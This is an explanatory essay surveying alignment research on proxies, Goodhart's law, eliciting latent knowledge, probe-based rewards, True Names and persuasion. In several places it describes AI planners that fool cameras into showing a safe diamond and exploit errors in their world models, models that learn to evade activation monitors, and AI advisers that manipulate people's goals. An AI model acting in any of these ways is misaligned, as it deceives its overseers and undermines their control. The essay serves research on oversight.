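Pretraining on human text already partly violates the requirement. Text describes how the world works as well as what people want, so a proxy learned from it reflects some knowledge of what is attainable. The theorem could still apply to the remaining uncertainty, but attainability would be higher and the bound lower.

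Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can do better than a proxy fixed in advance. They suggest that the agent could keep updating its proxy by using the designer's feedback, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, or learning from the environment what the designer wants. The theorem does not cover an updated proxy, but they prove nothing about whether one would be safe, and the designer would still have to judge unfamiliar outcomes correctly.

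Marklund and colleagues also claim that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. The claim may not extend to the finished system. Developers usually stop training early and deploy a model with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective. They leave open when such models are safe.

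### Goldilocks' Law

An agent that optimizes less strongly can do better with the same information. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget beats the contemporary value when optimized with some limited amount of pressure. They call this result *Goldilocks' Law*.

The limited agent starts from an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. It moves toward policies with higher proxy reward, but is penalized by its KL divergence from the starting mixture. A number λ sets the weight of the proxy reward relative to the penalty. At λ = 0 the agent doesn't move, and it earns exactly the contemporary value.

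The proof uses a proxy equal to a small fraction of the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Making the fraction small enough brings the information within any budget. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward at first rises at a rate equal to that fraction times the average variance of true value among the starting policies. This rate is positive if some starting policies are sometimes better than others, so a little optimization must increase the average true reward.

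The gain can be tiny. If the proxy contains one-hundredth of the true reward, and the starting policies' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, each unit of λ initially adds about 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, on a scale from −1 to 1. The theorem doesn't give the best achievable gain or the value of λ that achieves it.

Goldilocks' Law also guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, and a designer's actual proxy may be worse than the one in the proof. If a proxy's errors are largest on the worst policies, even slight optimization can lower true value. The law therefore explains how a score can be useful under weak optimization and catastrophic under strong optimization, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, but it doesn't give developers a stopping point.

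### A new definition of catastrophe

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, replaces both reference levels. It compares an agent with a *baseline value*, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent, including any improvements they would go on to make themselves. At the other end of the scale is the *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences. They define "unrelated" by taking the probability distribution over courses of events that the shortest computer program can describe, and requiring it to be independent of those preferences.

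The new definition also allows for degrees of catastrophe. Performance is *η-catastrophic* if the agent loses at least a fraction η of the gap between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline value, but it loses only a tiny fraction of the gap. In a small grid world with one location to seek and one to avoid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so an agent is 0.5-catastrophic if it scores 3.9 or less.

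Their more intuitive example is the computer game Minecraft, in which a player has spent a long time building a city. The simplest distributions might scatter blocks at random or fill the world with air. Either would destroy the city, so a fall to the orthogonal value undoes everything the player has achieved. The worst possible result might be even worse, such as a city of giant spider-shaped buildings if the designer has a phobia of spiders. Cross and colleagues reserve the word "catastrophe" for worst-case performance. Marklund and colleagues object that the worst case would take a malicious agent, while the usual concern is an agent that causes harm as a by-product of pursuing something else.

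They made the change because their earlier definition depended on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would bring about, which is not obvious and varies between environments. The new definition leaves that as a separate question. As a result, the bound on bits doesn't automatically apply to the new definition, because its proof compares the agent with one that optimizes an unrelated reward. Restating the bound would require showing that such an agent does about as badly as the orthogonal value. That is plausible for a superintelligent agent in a world like Minecraft, but the later paper doesn't prove it and gives no new bound.

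## Does finding the concept in the AI's own world model suffice?

Even if a safe score has to contain a lot of information about human preferences, the designers may not have to supply all of it. An AI that predicts the world well has probably learned much of it already, because what people want affects what happens. The designers could look for the relevant part of its world model and read the score from there.

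### A score that cameras cannot fool

The vault example of Christiano and colleagues shows why finding the concept in the AI's own world model is attractive. The AI searches over sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out the sequence whose video people would rate highest. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some of these keep the diamond safe, while others lose it and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. The videos look the same, so people give them the same rating.

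A predictor that correctly forecasts the video must somehow represent why a diamond still appears in it. If the reason is a picture in front of the lens, a readout could find that in the predictor's internal state. Scoring plans by whether the predictor represents the diamond as being in the vault would remove the reward for tampering. Christiano and colleagues hope that the AI could then search for plans as hard as before without an incentive to undermine its sensors.

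A score based on the AI's beliefs should also catch more fakes as the AI improves, because an AI that predicts better understands more ways of faking a video. A score based on appearances becomes less reliable as the AI gets better at planning and finds more convincing fakes.

A perfect Bayesian reasoner would not be subject to the optimizer's curse. But training only pushes a learned predictor toward good probabilities on average over its training cases, so it can be badly overconfident about the few plans a search selects.

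The case also depends on the AI having a usable concept to find. *Alignment By Default*, an essay on whether current methods might produce aligned AI without special effort, gives reasons to expect one. Neural networks trained for prediction often have a neuron, or a direction in their activations, that responds to trees, even though a simulation of every molecule in a forest could predict everything about its trees without any part that stands for "tree". The essay explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information that matters far away and drops details, such as the exact positions of molecules, whose effects noise wipes out. A network of limited size needs such summaries. The author gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would contain a similarly simple representation of human values.

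The author is much less confident that training would aim an AI at that representation. Any data about what people want is only a proxy for it, and a good enough learner will model the process that produced the data. Training could still work if the data are accurate enough to point to human values but too noisy for the AI to work out how people collected them. The author gives this a 10–20% chance of working if the representation exists, and the whole path about a 10% chance. The author considers finding the representation the main bottleneck, partly because nobody knows what kind of object to look for.

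A simple representation could still be wrong in unusual cases. For example, image classifiers have simple internal representations of many categories, but a search can find pictures that activate the wrong one.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues call a readout that restates the predictor's knowledge in human concepts a *direct translator*. They fear getting a *human simulator* instead, which infers what a person would conclude from only the predicted video and the actions. If people label only cases they fully understand, the two give identical answers throughout training. They differ when the AI tampers in a way that people can't detect, because the human simulator then reports that the diamond is safe.

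A human simulator is therefore a case of failed identification. Its answers are correct in typical cases, but the designers have found the concept "what people would believe" instead of "where the diamond is".

To succeed, a training method must produce a model that runs about as fast as an ordinary one, does its original task about as well, and never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any plausible predictor, however unlikely, for which it would fail. They want a method that keeps working as AI becomes more capable, since there may be little time to replace one that fails.

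They first looked for training data that would separate the two readouts. For example, one person could operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what really happened. This would expose a readout that simulates a careless observer, but one that simulates the best possible human observer would still get every label right. It would go wrong later, when the AI exploited something no human understands, such as an obscure transistor effect that corrupts a computer's memory. Using AI assistants to extend human understanding raises this limit but doesn't remove it, because training a network may remain a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow.

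They then tried penalties on how the readout computes its answers:

- *Length.* A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator only has to map concepts. But the mapping may grow longer as the predictor becomes more complex, and nothing obvious limits its length.
- *Computing time.* A translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But the questions in training may be easy enough for the simulator to answer cheaply too.
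- *Reading late results.* A simulator needs the finished video, which the predictor computes last. But suppose a robber rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. People's belief that it is safe is then settled before its fate is, so a readout that answers early can learn to report the belief.

The first of these problems weakens the claim that the score improves with the AI's understanding. A more capable predictor knows more, but its knowledge may be harder to translate. A translator also depends on the exact details of one predictor, and Christiano and colleagues note that many changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The designers would therefore have to find the concept again each time the world model changed substantially.

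The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, later offered prizes for new ideas. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, called the problem unsolved in the worst case but allowed that such cases might not come up in practice. One type of entry rewarded readouts whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because a pure human simulator would ignore that state. *ELK prize results* describes how a readout can get around this by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video.

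The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out these penalties, because it covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour, and the penalties depend on the model's internals. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

### From easy cases to every case

Suppose someone did find a reliable method. One response to the report argues that such a method would be suspiciously powerful. It assumes an algorithm that takes a predictor and a set of easy cases labelled by people, and produces a readout that meets two conditions. The readout never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may wrongly answer "no". It also answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The algorithm could then extend itself:

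1. Train on the easy cases and obtain a readout.
2. Add its new "yes" cases to the labelled set. Their labels must be correct, because the readout never wrongly answers "yes".
3. Find a predictor and a readout for the larger set, and let the combined system answer "yes" whenever any of its readouts does.
4. Repeat.

If a suitable predictor exists at every stage, the process can't get stuck before every case has an answer. A limited set of easy labels would then settle even the strangest cases. The argument's proponents didn't prove that the process gets that far, but they found no formal contradiction in the result.

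The proponents worry about where the information needed to generalize a concept correctly would come from. For example, an AI surgeon might turn a dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog's molecules would be reversed too, so it couldn't live on any food on Earth and would starve. Doing the same to a diamond would change nothing anyone cares about. Whether the concept "healthy" still applies after the operation depends on what people want from a healthy dog, and labels from someone who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would not include that. The proponents conclude that a reliable method would either fail to generalize or need an understanding of human values that nobody put into the data.

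Critics reply that the readout can leave unclear cases unresolved, because a planner can avoid them by requiring a definite "yes". They also object that the argument shifts from questions with objective answers to cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt. This shift requires the much stronger assumption that a suitable predictor exists for those cases too, so the strange conclusions that follow are unsurprising.

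The proponents answer that even deciding when a readout should stop requires an understanding of human values. Rotating a dog is harmless but mirroring it is fatal, and the geometry doesn't show which change stretches the concept too far. One critic suggests the process might settle on a limited set of safe cases, such as those that follow logically from the labelled ones.

The critics have the better argument about whether reliable identification is impossible, because the proof needs the stronger assumption. But the dog example is still a problem for a planner, because people can reject a plan even when the answer is correct in the sense they had in mind when they labelled the data.

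The argument also depends heavily on the readouts never passing a bad plan. Suppose each readout wrongly passes one bad plan in a million, and each makes different mistakes. After a hundred rounds, the combined system passes one bad plan in 10,000, the same error rate that caused the failure in the million-plan example. The true rate could be higher, because each round also trains on the mistakes of earlier ones.

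### Using the translator as a target

Even a perfect direct translator answers only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. It could tell us whether the diamond is on its pedestal, but not how good a future is. Christiano and colleagues sketch a way to use answers to the first kind of question to address the second. A person uses the translator to check what would happen to them over the next day under each plan, such as whether they would be fed. They then choose the future version of themselves, or another person, whom they would most trust to make further decisions. The AI predicts whom that person would choose in turn, and so on for many steps. The last person in the chain rates the original plan.

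Christiano and colleagues believe that ideas like this could produce a reward signal they would be happy for an AI to maximize. If so, identifying the concept would be most of what the designers need. But the proposal assumes that an AI can fairly easily keep people safe while it pursues complex plans, and that everyone in the chain reasons sensibly. Small errors at each step could also accumulate. Christiano and colleagues accept that risk as one people already take whenever they make choices that affect who they become.

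The optimizer's curse can also affect the chain, because each person in it picks a favourite person from all the futures the AI is considering. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that under some conditions this favourite may be unusually likely to choose badly, and they suggest spreading the choice over several people in such cases.

A planner could also exploit what the translator leaves out. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he answers "7" because tiny machines have influenced his neurons. Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the translator's explanation, since people have no better account of such choices anyway. A planner could therefore influence people in ways they would attribute to chance, and the translator's answers would all still meet the standard. Christiano and colleagues treat such subtle manipulation as a separate problem.

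### When the world model is wrong

Even a perfect translator repeats the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor wrongly represents a lock as unbreakable, the translator will report that the diamond is safe behind it.

Suppose a planner compares 100,000 plans for the vault. Fifty keep the diamond safe, 950 fool the camera, and 20 fail because the predictor is wrong about the lock. A score based on the video passes all 1,020, so a plan picked at random from those works about one time in twenty. A perfect translator rejects the 950 that fool the camera, and a plan picked from the remaining 70 works five times in seven. But if the robbers were so skilled that only one plan in the pool could stop them, the translator would pass 21 plans, and the chance of picking the one that works would fall to about one in twenty. Mistakes in the world model matter most when good plans are rare, which is also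 when people most want a powerful planner.

*Model-based reinforcement learning* is the branch of machine learning that deals with this problem most directly. The AI learns a *dynamics model*, which predicts the result of each action, and then plans by trying out actions inside the model. A well-known failure is *model exploitation*, in which the planner finds actions that do badly in the real environment but earn a high reward in the model only because the model is wrong about them.

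Long plans make the problem worse because each prediction becomes the input for the next. If every step made an existing error 10% larger, the error would be 2.6 times its original size after ten steps and about 117 times after fifty. The predicted states also drift away from the training data, to where training never corrected the dynamics model. The readout is less reliable there too, since its designers fitted it to familiar states. Longer plans also give the planner more to choose from. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 five-step plans and ten billion ten-step plans.

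Researchers therefore often keep the imagined sequences short, start them from states the AI has visited, and plan again after each new observation. They may also penalize plans that go outside the training data, or plans on which several dynamics models disagree. But a planner that looks only one hour ahead can't detect that its plan leaves the vault open next week, and one that stays near its data excludes most of the unfamiliar plans that make a powerful search useful.

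The AI can also carry out its plans and learn from the results. Christiano and colleagues expect that developers may have to retrain the predictor this way on increasingly sophisticated plans. This works well in a game, where the AI can lose and start again, but not when the first mistake loses the diamond.

### How far present-day readouts can be trusted

Most of the available evidence on readouts comes from probes on language models. Mallen and colleagues' probes usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was false, especially in the middle layers. The vault would need probes that work as well on concepts and situations far from their training data.

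*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies that give reasons for doubt. They found that probes for grammar did not carry over from one domain to another, and that a probe can be perfectly accurate about a feature the model doesn't use. The second finding matters for planning because if the predictor doesn't use a feature in its predictions, training it to predict better doesn't train it to keep that feature accurate in unusual cases.

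### Internal features as training rewards

Two recent experiments used probe readings to train a model and then checked whether the readings stayed accurate. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open language model, to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, labelled claims as supported or false and judged attempts to fix the false ones. The researchers fitted probes to predict those labels from the activations of a frozen copy of Gemma. When a probe flagged a claim, the model in training had to keep, retract or correct it. Another probe scored the result, and reinforcement learning trained the model to raise that score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

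The trained model made 58% fewer false claims when it ran with the monitoring probes and chose the best of 32 attempted fixes. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from the fixes themselves, and 35 came from the way fixes in the text changed what the model wrote next. The untrained model made roughly 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so the reduction did not come from saying less.

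The reward probes appear to have stayed accurate. Prasad and colleagues ran them on the trained model's own activations instead of the frozen copy's, and the rates of successful corrections and retractions barely changed, though they checked only one training run. Best-of-n sampling from the untrained model also kept improving up to 256 attempts. With 256 attempts, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often than choices based on Gemma's own written ratings.

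This is a good result, but under moderate optimization pressure. Choosing the best of 256 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 4.5, and reinforcement learning ran for only 360 steps. Gemini also supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so a false claim that it judged true could count as a success in both. The researchers audited the labels by hand, but the experiment still has a small-scale version of the vault's problem, because it can't fully separate a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks Gemini's judgments.

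Prasad and colleagues attribute the lack of cheating to the frozen copy and the checks on the text, and warn that further optimization might change the result. Freezing stops the model being trained from altering the activations that the probe reads, but that model can still find text that the frozen copy misjudges. In that respect a probe on a frozen model is a reward model, and the rise and fall seen with other reward models could occur here too.

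Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, asked a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond to toxic online comments. It wrote five answers to each prompt. Either a text classifier or a set of probes picked the least and most toxic answers, and direct preference optimization trained the model to prefer the least toxic ones. Before training, 23% of its answers were toxic.

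The researchers measured a probe's accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random toxic answer above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They tested probes they had kept out of training and new ones fitted afterwards.

| Used to choose answers | Toxic answers after training | Accuracy of held-out probes | Accuracy of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.87 | 0.77 |
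| One probe | 14% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The probes used for training also stayed accurate, at about 0.98. Surprisingly, training on the text classifier reduced the probes' accuracy more than training on the probes did. Wehner and Fritz suspect that training a model to prefer answers by their probe scores encourages it to keep the features the probes read. However, the pressure was light because the probes scored each answer only once, before training, so the model never searched for new answers that they would misjudge. The results come from a single training run, and the differences in toxicity amount to three or four answers on 100 test prompts.

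A second method applied the probe more directly. The researchers trained the model on toxic comments and penalized activations that the probe classified as toxic, so training could change the activations themselves. The penalty reduced the share of toxic answers only from 38% to 35%. Training made the model's toxicity slightly harder to detect with the probes used in the penalty, whose accuracy fell from 0.97 to between 0.94 and 0.96, but new probes detected it as accurately as before. Other researchers have found that models trained against monitors of their internal activations can learn to evade those monitors, depending on the monitor and the training method.

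Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity because it is easy to judge from the text, so they could check the results. The vault needs a readout for cases where the output looks fine and only the internal state shows that something is wrong.

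## Could a concept be exact enough to maximize?

Even a perfect readout can only return the concept that the world model contains. If that concept is too imprecise to stay correct under strong optimization, better probes won't help. Some researchers therefore look for formulations of human concepts that would stay correct under any optimization.

### True Names

In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth uses the term *True Name* for a mathematical formulation of an intuitive concept that keeps working as intended under a great deal of optimization pressure. Most measures stop working under that much pressure. In a story Wentworth retells, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless ones. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got lumps of steel.

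Wentworth uses an example from security engineering to counter the conclusion, which many people reach, that every measure must eventually fail. Engineers want the radio signals that leak from their equipment to reveal nothing about the data inside. They design the equipment so that the signal has zero correlation with the data, but an eavesdropper still recovers some of the data by using more complicated statistics. If the engineers had achieved zero *mutual information*, no eavesdropper could have learned anything about the data from the signal.

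For example, suppose the secret is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the equipment emits a signal equal to the secret's square. The correlation between the secret and the signal is zero, because the signal is the same for −1 and 1. But a listener who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who receives a 1 can rule out 0. The signal reveals 0.92 of the secret's 1.58 bits. With zero mutual information, the signal would have the same distribution whatever the secret was, so no method, including those not yet invented, could use it to improve a guess about the secret.

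However, it covers only the variables in the formula. Suppose the secret is a single random bit, the radio signal is another, and the power consumption is high when the two differ and low when they match. Neither measurement alone reveals anything about the secret, but someone who has both can work it out. The engineers needed zero mutual information between the secret and everything an eavesdropper could observe, taken together. A correct formula can still fail if an optimizer has options that the formula's designers left out.

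### Close enough everywhere

Scott Garrabrant, who helped distinguish the four variants of Goodhart's law, mostly agrees with Wentworth but disputes his definition of a True Name. Wentworth originally described a True Name as precise enough to withstand optimization. Garrabrant replied that precision seems far from the point, since it is in one sense the opposite of generality, and True Names are very general. He considers robustness closer, but a consequence of having a True Name rather than the definition, just as resistance to being pushed is a consequence of inertia. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and largely accepted the point, though he thought robustness might be sufficient for a True Name.

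The distinction affects how researchers would search for a True Name. If robustness were the definition, they could propose formulas, attack them and keep the survivors. But a surviving formula may only have faced weak attackers, as KataGo's defences had until researchers trained new adversaries. Wentworth's comments on the history of physics suggest a better method. Physicists trust the modern notion of force largely because it has a fixed relationship to mass and acceleration across a very wide range of experiments. Researchers would similarly look for one formula that fits many instances of a concept, then try to prove that anything satisfying it has the properties people expect.

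A more practical objection is that the mutual information between two physical signals is never exactly zero, and nobody could confirm it if it were. Suppose two independent fair coins are each tossed three times, and both come up heads, heads, tails. The mutual information estimated from those tosses alone is 0.92 bits, although the true value is zero. Engineers therefore work with tolerances, and might put enough lead around the equipment to make the remaining signal too weak to matter.

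This is a good argument against demanding exactness, but choosing a tolerance still requires measuring the right quantity. Suppose the background noise is normally distributed and a million times as powerful as the leaked signal. Each sample then reveals at most about 0.0000007 bits. A listener who takes a million samples a second gets at most 0.7 bits a second, and needs at least six minutes to recover a 256-bit key. If the engineers cut the signal's power by another factor of a million, the listener needs at least eleven years. A small correlation doesn't limit the leak in this way, because the signal in the earlier example had a correlation of zero and still revealed more than half of the secret.

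Wentworth makes a similar argument about scores. If a score is within ε of the true value for every option, the option with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. For example, if a diamond scorer is never wrong by more than 100 grams, maximizing it loses at most 200 grams, however many plans the planner compares. Wentworth concludes that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization, not approximation. Scores fail when they are approximately right in only one region and the optimizer leaves it.

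A concept can be safe to maximize without being exact, but only if its error stays within a limit on every option the planner can reach. Tests on sampled cases can't establish that limit.

### From radio signals to values

The security engineers knew before they had a formula that they wanted eavesdroppers to learn nothing, so they could prove that zero mutual information achieves this. Nobody has an equally clear statement of what a formula for "good outcome" should achieve. Wentworth himself writes of the True Name of human values "insofar as such a thing exists". If it exists and is short, the information bound of Marklund and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

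Wentworth suggests that researchers could instead look for a *pointer* to human values, meaning something that generates the right values without anyone having to write them down. He thinks competitive markets and sellers' reputations do this for nails. Nobody has to define a good nail, because buyers stop buying bad ones.

Critics object that this works only in conditions close to today's, and that a clever enough factory owner could get around the market. Wentworth replies that economists have a formal theory of efficient markets, so they know which conditions the pointer depends on. That is an advantage over an ordinary proxy, but a very capable AI could violate those conditions. Designers could then recognize that the pointer had failed, but the theory wouldn't give them a better one.

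He also proposes finding True Names for substitutes for human values, such as "do what I mean" or *corrigibility*, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. These might be simpler, and they would let people fix mistakes.

The security example also involves an eavesdropper who is hostile from the start. Alignment researchers hope to build an AI that wants its designers' plan to succeed, and such an AI might not exploit every small gap. If they succeed, a concept could be good enough without a guarantee as strong as the one for zero mutual information.

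### Natural abstractions

The main reason to expect clean formulations of everyday concepts is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which combines three claims. The first is that most physical systems have a short summary that contains nearly everything relevant to things far away from them. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, for example, but predicting the rest of the machine requires only the gear's angle of rotation. The second claim is that everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind, and the third is that a wide variety of minds, including AIs, will come to use the same ones.

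If the hypothesis is true, an AI trained to predict the world should have concepts much like ours, so ontology identification should be feasible for those concepts. People should also be able to learn many of the AI's unfamiliar concepts. Wentworth's example is people from a culture that has never seen snow. They have no concept of it, but would immediately recognize it as a distinct thing if they moved somewhere snowy.

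The evidence is mixed. Separately trained image networks develop many of the same internal features, which supports the hypothesis. But image classifiers often rely on texture where people rely on shape, and they use signals that people don't notice. Wentworth expects that enough data will overwhelm most differences in how minds start out. Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, has suggested that a network's concepts may become more like human ones as it approaches human ability, then become alien as it goes beyond.

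Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gave a 70% chance that predictive systems would contain a simple representation of human values. He later explained that he meant the *inputs* to human values, the things in the world that people care about, and raised his estimate to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values themselves are a natural abstraction, mainly because they can differ widely between distant cultures.

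An AI could therefore share all our concepts and still lack a ready-made representation of how to trade off one good thing against another. Neth's example of happiness and beauty showed that maximizing one good thing alone is unsafe, even with a perfect concept of it.

A shared concept can also fail because it is a summary that leaves out details. Astronomers predict a planet's orbit by treating its star as a single point. For the Earth, ignoring the Sun's shape causes an error of at most a few parts in 100,000, because the error shrinks with the square of the distance. But the same approximation could be badly wrong for a probe skimming the star's surface. Similarly, "tree" and "healthy dog" leave out the arrangement of molecules, which ordinary events rarely change in a way that matters. A planner that can rearrange molecules could change those details, as in the case of the mirror-image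 dog.

Even a perfectly accurate description of a category can be a bad target. Suppose an AI correctly describes pictures of trees as varying independently along 3,072 directions, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one in each. Nearly every tree picture then lies about 55 units from the average picture, and practically none lies within 50. But the probability density is highest at the average, so an optimizer that looks for the picture with the highest density would return the average, which is probably a blur unlike any real picture of a tree. The AI's description is accurate and good for recognizing and predicting trees, but its designers used it for a different purpose.

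### Counsel and manipulation

A concept can be simple and familiar to nearly everyone without corresponding to anything in the world. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suspects this is true of several concepts that alignment researchers want to use as targets.

Byrnes's main example is manipulation. An AI adviser should inform people without manipulating them, but good advice also changes what people want. He thinks people tell advice from manipulation by tracing an action back to its source. If Bob lies to Alice about what a button does and she presses it, the act seems to come from Bob's will instead of hers. This treats a person's will as a starting point with no causes of its own. But people's desires depend on hunger, upbringing and conversation, and the better an AI can predict those influences, the less sense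 the distinction makes within its world model. Designers could correctly identify the human concept of manipulation and still find that it no longer guides the AI.

Byrnes considers several replacements:

- *Comparison with inaction.* The AI manipulates someone if they end up wanting something different from what they would have wanted had it done nothing. But telling people true facts can also change what they want.
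- *Comparison with ideal reflection.* The AI manipulates someone if it moves them away from what they would conclude after unlimited thought. Byrnes finds this worth considering, but he doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result and doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it.
- *Indifference.* The AI provides information without caring what people end up wanting. But Byrnes thinks an AI can't explain something new and difficult without caring whether people understand it, and what they believe affects what they want.
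- *Limited impact.* The AI avoids large effects on people's goals. But good counsel can have large effects too.

His current guess is that manipulation, empowerment, corrigibility and related concepts have no True Names, or none that would help with alignment. He worries that an AI with its own goal could gradually shift people's norms toward that goal while counting every step as helpful advice. People already do something similar when they describe their own influence over others as inspiration or leadership.

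Wentworth offers a reason to think a True Name exists. A general intelligence solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones. The part of the mind working on one of these could often do better by taking over the other parts, but a mind whose parts did this constantly would be bad at complicated tasks. Capable minds must therefore have some way to stop their parts from manipulating one another, and perhaps they all arrive at the same one. Wentworth calls this argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it doesn't show what the solution looks like.

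Byrnes answers that human minds don't have such separate parts. Someone drying a sweater to wear tonight keeps the evening in mind throughout, so the smaller goal doesn't displace the larger one. Wentworth points out that people often lose sight of the larger goal. Even if Wentworth is right that minds need a solution, the same solution might not work for the relationship between AIs and people, because the parts of a mind can protect goals that the whole mind has already set, but people are still working out what they want.

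### Where people's values come apart

Human judgment may not have an answer for the extreme cases either. In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. The lines share a route from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but then they split, and one ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories likewise agree that stealing from the poor is wrong and giving to charity is good, because people designed them to fit such cases. Taken to extremes, one theory recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, and another spending all our time singing songs of praise.

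Examples on which different versions of a concept agree can't show which version someone holds, and many people have never chosen one. The true value of an extreme outcome may then be undefined, as it was for a crystal of carbon-14. The answer hardly mattered for the crystal, but almost everything depends on it when an AI maximizes "good outcome".

Carlsmith uses this to question a standard argument about AI. The argument is that two value functions can agree on all familiar options but be unrelated across the far larger range that a superintelligence could search. The best outcome by one function would then be no better than a random outcome by the other. Yudkowsky has argued on similar grounds that a future shaped by slightly wrong values could be worthless, for example a future without boredom, in which people repeat a single ideal experience forever.

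Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would welcome such a future. If the argument is right, their values are as disastrous by Yudkowsky's standards as those of an AI that only wants paperclips. The argument applies to people as well as AIs. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, share a lot with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss, while the second would be content to leave it empty. Even two classical utilitarians might disagree about the perfect form of happiness. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people shouldn't trust their own future selves, since reading a book could change their values slightly.

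Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would use such power to create a far better future than a paperclip maximizer would. If so, some differences in values are survivable even under extreme optimization, and researchers could study which ones. To show that the kind of difference matters, he cites an example from Katja Grace, who studies AI risk. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but networks trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

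The argument also assumes that agreement between two value functions disappears completely at the extremes. Carlsmith says its supporters need to explain much more about when and why that happens. The mathematics of Goodhart's law supports his point, because its results depended on how errors and true values are related at the extremes.

He also questions the assumption that a single agent will gain control of everything and optimize without limit. People with different values live together partly because none of them has that much power. He therefore sees alignment as partly a problem about the balance of power. But he warns that many powerful AIs with different values wouldn't be enough, because people could still fare badly if none of the AIs cared about them.

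### Goodhart's law without true values

If some outcomes have no true value, the usual form of Goodhart's law doesn't cover them, because it compares a score with the true value. In his essay series *Reducing Goodhart*, Charlie Steiner tries to do without that comparison. He treats people as physical systems, and their preferences as part of the models that observers build to understand them. One observer might say that a reluctant addict wants heroin, and another that he wants to be free of it, even if they agree on everything the addict has done.

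In Steiner's version of the law, when an optimizer makes the world extremely good according to one interpretation of human values, the result is often bad according to others. The closing essay, *Goodhart: Endgame*, observes that most of the familiar examples involve people who were wrong about what behaviour a measure would produce. Assuming that there are true values works well in those cases, since the nail planners, for instance, would have recognized a good nail. Steiner's version is more useful when well-informed people disagree or when one person can't decide.

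Suppose one plan scores 100, −50 and −40 under three reasonable interpretations of someone's values, and another scores 12, 10 and 11. An AI could choose the second plan without deciding which interpretation is right. This resembles taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models, so it probably has the same weakness, which is that a plan that every interpretation overrates will still pass.

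Steiner's own recommendations are broader. He wants an AI to consider the whole range of human values, let people influence how it interprets them, and be cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar conditions. He also wants it to avoid blatant harm, which it can do without resolving the harder questions.

One critic replied that many of Steiner's arguments show only that true values would be hard to infer, not that they don't exist. The critic also noted that giving up on true values doesn't make alignment easier, since the usual warnings about proxies already assume the most favourable case, where there is a right answer to aim for. Both points seem correct, but Steiner's restatement is useful because it lets researchers describe a failure without first settling what the right answer was.

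### Moving the judges

If people can say how they want to be interpreted, their answers become part of the target, and an optimizer can change those answers as well as satisfy them. Small changes to a picture can alter what people see, and conversation can alter what they believe and choose.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI systems and humans persuade people. They ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

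AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The AI still won after the experts used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what it would have written at key moments. But coached experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that its advantage came from supplying more information faster.

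In the final study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

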